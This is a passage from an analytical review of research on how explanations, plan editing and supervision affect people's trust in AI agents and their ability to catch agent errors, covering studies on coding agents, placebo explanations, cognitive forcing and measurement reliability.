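Neither editing the assistant's plans nor supervising its work consistently improved results, and the effects depended on where the assistant went wrong. Three of the plans were already good, and editing made all three worse on average. In the alarm task, success fell from 95% to 75% among people who could edit the plan but not supervise. One flawed plan put two currency transactions into a single step, so the assistant carried out only one. Nobody completed this task without editing the plan, and only 10% to 13% did when they could edit it. Supervision clearly helped only in a travel task where the plan was good but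 the assistant usually picked the wrong itinerary. Success there rose from 6% to 23%, so most supervisors still approved the wrong trip or failed to correct it.

Involvement didn't make people's trust better calibrated either. He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated if a person trusted a perfect plan or distrusted a flawed one. People's trust was calibrated about half the time in all four groups. Those who couldn't edit the plans trusted the perfect ones at least 81% of the time, but distrusted the flawed ones no more than 21% of the time. The researchers conclude that plausible plans mislead people.

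That conclusion is reasonable, but the measure exaggerates the problem. People were asked whether carrying out the plan could give a correct outcome. The assistant acting alone completed the credit card task 78% of the time with a plan that counted as flawed, and failed the travel task 94% of the time with a plan that counted as perfect. People who trusted the credit card plan therefore had some justification, and those who trusted the travel plan were scored as correct even though the assistant usually failed.

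People who took part in planning or execution also reported a higher workload. If their extra work doesn't improve results on average, it makes sense to involve them only at the steps where the agent is likely to fail. But an agent that could reliably identify those steps would already need much less supervision.

### Code that looks right

Coding agents produce work that people can test by running it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a visible defect that made the automatic tests fail in two, and had a silent defect that the tests didn't catch in the other two. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

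Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. In the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 34 times. Average confidence was nearly as high for defective solutions as for repaired ones, and it stayed high in the second half of the session, after participants had learned how their first solutions had done.

Most people did check the code. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got.

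| Stage reached | Attempts (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(People fixed two more defects in other ways.) The largest drop is between the first two rows. In one task, the code had to add up a member's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. To think of that test, people had to consider what could go wrong with refunds.

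Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the code were more informative than their confidence ratings. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they caught. People who generally rated themselves as thorough didn't check more than others, so the rating is useful for comparing one person's tasks but not for comparing people. Finding a defect may also have made people feel thorough.

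The experiment didn't vary what the agent explained, so it can't show whether a trace would have helped. To be useful, a trace would have had to help people decide what to test. Encouraging them to look again would have made little difference, since they had already looked in 65 of the 71 cases. The defects varied greatly in difficulty. People fixed 75% of them in one task and 8% in another, so the overall rate of 39% depends on which defects the researchers chose.

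### When agents make fewer mistakes

In most of these experiments, at least half of the results were wrong. A better agent makes fewer errors, so checking can catch fewer of them and may reject more correct results. In the final browser study, people using the ordinary trace found 54% of the errors and rejected 8% of the correct results. The table applies those rates to 1,000 results from a weak agent and 1,000 from a strong one.

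| | Agent wrong 50% of the time | Agent wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 271 | 27 |
| Errors missed | 229 | 23 |
| Right results rejected | 42 | 79 |
| Judgements right | 729 | 898 |
| Judgements right if the person accepts everything | 500 | 950 |

Checking is well worth it with the weak agent, but with the strong agent about three out of four rejections would be mistaken, and someone who accepted everything would be right more often than someone who checked. Checking the strong agent could still be worthwhile if a missed error, such as a payment to the wrong account, does serious harm and a mistaken rejection wastes only a few minutes. The example assumes that people would check both agents in the same way, and the 8% comes from just two rejections. Still, it shows why an overall accuracy score becomes less useful as agents improve, and why researchers should weigh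 the harm from overreliance and underreliance separately.

People probably check differently when errors are rare. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This suggests a single success can make people less careful. However, the second figure comes from six people, and participants did no better overall on silent defects after a visible failure than before one. In earlier interviews by the same researchers, regular AI users described the same habit, and one said they stopped checking closely once they knew the AI was doing a good job.

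Rare errors also take many trials to study. If an agent is wrong once in 20 tasks, someone who judges eight results will see an average of 0.4 errors. Researchers can get enough errors by planting them or selecting failures, as all of these experiments did in some way, but participants who see errors often may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

The errors that remain may also be harder for the user to recognise. In the coding experiment, people who called themselves advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so programming skill seems to be what mattered. One participant, who understood the expected output but "not all of the implementation", accepted the code after testing it. Agents let people produce work they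 couldn't have done themselves, and a detailed trace is of limited use to someone who can't judge its steps.

Automatic checks might make up for some of this missing knowledge. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users about finding errors in long reasoning traces. The users described repetitive text and conclusions they couldn't connect to earlier steps, and some searched the web to check claims. The researchers then built a tool that splits a trace into steps, searches for evidence on each factual claim and uses a logic program to test whether each conclusion follows from its premises.

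The tool marks suspicious steps, and the user decides whether they are wrong. It marks a claim as an error if sources conflict or if it finds no sources, so users will see false alarms and need some knowledge of the subject to dismiss them. The 16 people who tried the tool found it helpful, but the evidence comes from interviews and two case studies. Chen and colleagues didn't run a controlled test of whether people find more errors with it.

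Users know more than the agent about what they want. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affected the price. Even a more capable agent can't know where the family lives unless someone tells it, but the family can correct the assumption immediately if they see it. Participants in the browser studies particularly valued the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors.

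Such cases are difficult to score because there may be no single right answer. The aquarium's prices changed from day to day, and the three participants who noticed wanted different calculations: an average, the highest price, or weekend prices only. In their first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore judged each result by what that participant had asked for. Their later studies used benchmark questions with answers fixed in advance, which made errors easier to count but left out judgments only the user could make.

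## Why trust and performance come apart

The usual argument for explanations has four steps. An explanation helps a person understand the agent, that understanding adjusts how much they trust it, their trust guides how much they rely on it, and relying on it more appropriately improves their results. If every step worked well, researchers could replace performance tests with a trust questionnaire.

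An explanation improves understanding only if it contains something true about the agent and people take it in. Often people only feel that they understand, as in the illusion of explanatory depth. But understanding can really improve, as it did for people who saw the Minecraft agent's decision tree.

Understanding then has to raise trust if the agent is reliable and lower it if it isn't. But as the pet puzzles illustrated, someone can know an agent's rule without knowing when it fails. A defender of explanations could reply that some rules are clearly bad. For example, anyone who learns that a lending agent ignores applicants' debts has a reason to trust it less.

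Trust is a general attitude toward an agent, but people have to decide separately whether to accept each piece of its advice. A person may correctly believe that an agent is right 75% of the time on two-way choices and still not know which quarter of its advice is wrong. If they accept a random 75% of the advice and choose the other option for the rest, they will be right in 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of cases, compared with 75% if they accept all of it. Trust still matters, because it affects whether people use the agent at all and how closely they check it.

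People's results with an agent depend on how well they judge when to rely on it and on whether they can find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine two people who classify images into 1,000 categories with an agent that is right only 10% of the time. Both can tell perfectly when it is right. Avery gets 80% right alone and 82% with the agent, while Blake gets 50% alone and 55% with it. Measuring reliance as well as results is useful because it separates how well people use advice from how good they are at the task.

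An explanation's effect shrinks at each step from understanding to trust, reliance and results, even if no step fails. Suppose an explanation raises understanding by 0.6 standard deviations, and each later effect is 60% as large as the one before it. Trust would rise by 0.36 standard deviations, reliance by 0.22 and results by 0.13. Detecting the effect on results would take almost eight times as many people as detecting the effect on trust, so a study could easily find that an explanation raises trust but miss its effect on results.

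### Persuading without informing

A reason can persuade people even if it tells them nothing. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, tested this at a library copying machine, where a researcher asked people for permission to go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed without being given a reason, 94% agreed when the reason was "because I'm in a rush", and 93% agreed when it was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a copying machine.

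The experiment had been cited 1,514 times by March 2024, according to the blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), but it had only 120 participants across six conditions. In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), a partial replication, Folkes found that people's willingness to agree depended on the kind of reason they heard. Empty reasons may therefore be less persuasive than they appeared in the original experiment.

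Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tried the same idea with an AI in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people used a mock-up of an app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. One group saw no explanations. Another saw real ones, for example that the app used her age, weight and height to calculate a minimum calorie intake. The third saw placebo explanations, such as that the app needed these details because the algorithm required them.

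| People who... | No explanation | Placebo | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| agreed that they understood how it processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| chose the recommended salad, although the mother disliked salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The placebo raised trust and people's sense of understanding about as much as the real explanations did. But the groups were tiny, and the difference in salad choices could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09 by a rough calculation). The placebo text also promised that the recommended meal would give the best result, and that promise may have persuaded people more than simply being given a reason.

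Eiband and colleagues suggest that researchers use placebo explanations as a baseline. This comes closer to measuring the effect of an explanation's content than a comparison with an AI-only condition does, because that comparison also includes the effect of having an explanation at all.

People do notice some bad explanations, but this can also lead them to misjudge a system. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. They judged the classifier partly by how sensible it looked. In a study by Lakkaraju and Bastani, which Buçinca and colleagues cite in their paper on the food study, participants trusted a biased model almost ten times as much with misleading explanations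 as with truthful ones that revealed the bias.

Length and polish may also make explanations more persuasive. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, describes an experiment in which Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 people a language model's answers. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Koch suggests that people confuse following a fluent text with understanding it. But long explanations aren't necessarily easy to read, and people may instead take length as a sign of expertise. The study of driving rules varied ease of reading more directly. People found the easier text more useful than the decision tree but predicted the car's behavior less accurately with it.

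### The effort of checking

People may also ignore an informative explanation because using it is too much work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is partly a choice. A person can accept the advice, check it or do the task alone, and weighs the effort of each option against its benefits. As a simplified formula, checking is worthwhile if

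(1 − a)·k·v > e,

where a is the agent's accuracy, k is the chance that a check catches and corrects an error, v is the value of a right answer and e is the cost of the effort. (This assumes that people never reject right advice by mistake.) An explanation encourages checking if it raises k or lowers e. Many don't lower e by much. For example, reading an argument about a comprehension question can take as much effort as answering the question.

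Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account using mazes with four possible exits, only one of which was real. An AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. As an explanation, it highlighted a path to that exit, and the path went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

| What the researchers varied | New participants | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
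| Maze size, with or without a highlighted path | 340 | Lower with the path in the largest mazes, no clear difference in smaller ones |
| Written directions instead of a highlighted path | 170 | Higher than with the highlighted path, and no clear difference from having no explanation |
| A path that stopped or turned blue at the wall | 31 | 0% with the blue path |
| A bonus of 50 cents or 1 cent per correct maze | 114 | Lower with the larger bonus |

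The bonus experiment is the best evidence that people choose how much to check. If people accepted wrong advice only because they couldn't recognise it, paying them more wouldn't help. It was also reasonable for them to check more when the bonus was larger. If an AI is wrong one time in five, catching all its errors earns at most 10 cents per maze with the large bonus and 0.2 cents with the small one.

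The evidence on maze size is less clear. The researchers conclude that explanations make no difference in easy mazes, but their estimate is so uncertain that the benefit could be as large as in the hardest ones. They also compared people who saw written directions or a blue path with participants recruited earlier, rather than assigning everyone to groups at random, and only 15 people saw the blue path.

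Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. People can check a proposed path through a large maze by following it, without the long search needed to find one. They can also verify that Einstein was born in Ulm by reading a sentence from a trusted source that says so. But highlighting the most influential words in a film review doesn't let people verify whether the review is positive, because the other words may matter more.

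They support this with 29 results from earlier studies. In all five cases where they judge that the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three it was also true without explanations.

The results were already known when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification. They also treat verification as a matter of degree, so it is easy to call any successful explanation verifiable. But they make a prediction that others could test. If an AI says which of three exits is nearest, showing the path to that exit shouldn't help much, because another exit might be nearer, but showing the shortest path to each exit should help, because people can compare them.

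If Fok and Weld are right, people can skip most of the usual four steps. Someone can check an AI's path through a maze by following it, without understanding how the AI found it or trusting the AI. The path also doesn't need to accurately reflect how the AI searched. An explanation can therefore improve decisions without changing trust. An explanation that reassures people but gives them nothing to check can increase trust without improving decisions.

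Checking an explanation can also show that it is wrong without showing the right answer. If the AI's path through a maze crosses a wall, the AI may still be right that the exit can be reached. The person then has to solve the maze from scratch, so the explanation has saved no time.

### Making people think first

If people skip explanations to save effort, a designer can make skipping harder. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people, who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a photographed meal and replace it with a low-carbohydrate ingredient similar in flavour. A simulated AI gave advice with explanations and picked the right ingredient 75% of the time.

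Each participant tried two of the study's designs. One design had no AI. Others showed the advice and explanation immediately, in some cases with a warning when the AI was uncertain. Three "cognitive forcing" designs prompted people to think first by making them choose for themselves before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
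|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient found, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient found when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient accepted | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Trust (1 to 5) | n/a | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use it often (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the system complex (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with cognitive forcing, but they didn't find significantly more of the right ingredients overall, so they must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. By a rough calculation, their accuracy in those cases fell from about 72% to 67%. When the researchers also counted the choice of replacement, people accepted 26% of wrong suggestions with cognitive forcing and 30% without it, which was not a significant difference.

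In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, people rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex than the designs that showed advice immediately, but trust and preference didn't differ significantly between the two groups of designs. The three forcing designs also didn't differ significantly from each other in ratings or performance. These results only partly support the trade-off the paper reports, in which people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most.

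People who trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong, but this correlation across individuals doesn't show that a design has to lose people's trust to make them more careful.

The researchers also divided participants by need for cognition, a personality trait reflecting how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, people high in this trait got the full answer right 2% of the time with immediate advice and 11% with cognitive forcing. For people low in it, the figures were 3% and 6%, and the difference wasn't significant. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that cognitive forcing mainly helps people who already like to think. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient (8% to 29%, and 9% to 26%), so the conclusion depends on the measure.

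In the maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether the effect of explanations on overreliance depended on the same trait. They found no clear evidence that it did in the hardest mazes, though their estimate was imprecise.

In the apartment and devil's advocate studies, people also followed wrong advice less often when something prompted them to think, though in the devil's advocate study they rejected more correct advice too. There is weaker evidence that such prompts also make people trust an agent less.

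### Explanations that add nothing

Some explanations can't improve judgement even if people read them carefully, because they contain nothing that distinguishes right advice from wrong. Suppose an agent is right 75% of the time, and its explanations sound convincing in 90% of cases when it is right and 90% when it is wrong. After reading a convincing explanation, a person should still think the advice has a 75% chance of being right.

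Now suppose that 90% of explanations for right advice sound convincing, but only 50% of those for wrong advice do. The chance that convincing advice is right becomes

(0.75 × 0.9) / (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5) ≈ 84%,

and the chance that unconvincing advice is right is only 37.5%. Someone who accepts the convincing advice and rejects the rest will be right 80% of the time, compared with 75% for accepting everything. If a developer then improves the agent's writing so that its wrong answers sound as convincing as its right ones, people may like the explanations more, but the five-point gain disappears.

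Sometimes no explanation could contain the information needed to predict whether the agent's advice will turn out to be right. Fok and Weld describe two loan applicants with identical records, one of whom later defaults while the other repays. The agent gives the same advice on both, and any explanation based on those records will also be the same. An experiment that scores reliance by outcome would count following the advice as right for one applicant and wrong for the other.

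One proposal is to judge reliance by expected accuracy rather than by outcome. Under this standard, people should follow the agent when it is more likely than they are to be right, given what they know at the time, and otherwise follow their own judgment. This is fairer to people who make sensible decisions and have bad luck, but it is harder to measure because researchers have to estimate how accurate the person and the agent would be in each kind of case.

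People may also lack the knowledge to use the information they get. A highlighted area on a prostate scan can help only someone who knows where the prostate is. Even a path through a maze is useful only to people who know that it mustn't cross a wall.

An explanation can still help by pointing out something people could have noticed but didn't. Everyone in the food study could see the plate, but a list of recognised ingredients might make them look again and notice that the listed "avocado" was an apple. Information about the agent's record can also help. Fok and Weld give the example of automatic exposure on a camera, which usually works but fails in snow. Photographers who know this can override it without understanding how it measures light.

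### Noise in the measures

Trust and performance can also appear more weakly related than they are because researchers measure both imperfectly. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between people. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other).

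Suppose the true correlation between trust and performance is 0.5. A trust questionnaire has a reliability of 0.82, and a performance test with eight tasks has a reliability of 0.40, because luck has a large influence on such a short test. The observed correlation would be

0.5 × √(0.82 × 0.40) ≈ 0.29.

Squaring the two correlations shows that trust would actually share 25% of its variation with performance but would appear to share only 8%. Lengthening the test to 32 comparable tasks would raise its reliability to about 0.73 and the observed correlation to about 0.39. Measuring trust with a single statement, as in both food experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, probably makes the trust measure less reliable too.

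Noise doesn't explain all of the gap. In the puzzle experiment, perceived explainability and accuracy had a correlation of 0.15, and correcting it for the same two reliabilities would raise it only to about 0.26. In the first food experiment, people trusted the AI more with the explanations that helped them catch fewer errors. Random error makes this reversal less certain, but it doesn't systematically reverse a relation.

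### When both should rise

Even an ideal explanation wouldn't always raise trust. Whether it should depends on how much people trust the agent to begin with.

| Situation | Trust should | Performance should |
|---|---|---|
| People trust a good agent too little, and an explanation reveals why its advice is sound | Rise | Rise |
| People trust a poor agent too much, and an explanation reveals its errors | Fall | Rise |
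| People trust the agent about the right amount, and an explanation makes errors easy to spot | Stay about the same | Rise |

Trust and performance should rise together only in the first case. The paper-mill operators who rejected useful controllers might have benefited from trusting a machine more. The same may be true of the participants in the first food experiment, since the AI was right more often than they were, and explanations raised both their trust and their accuracy.

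For the other two cases, it makes more sense to ask people how useful the explanation is than how much they trust the agent. In the last maze experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues measured usefulness through choices instead of ratings. 76 people chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's answer and earning fewer credits for solving it with an explanation. The researchers adjusted the lower payment after each choice to find how many credits people would give up for the explanation.

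People gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for written directions. The highlighted path had also reduced overreliance more, so in this case people valued the explanation that helped them more, probably because they had tried both and noticed how much work each saved. Errors that an explanation leads people to miss are much harder to notice.
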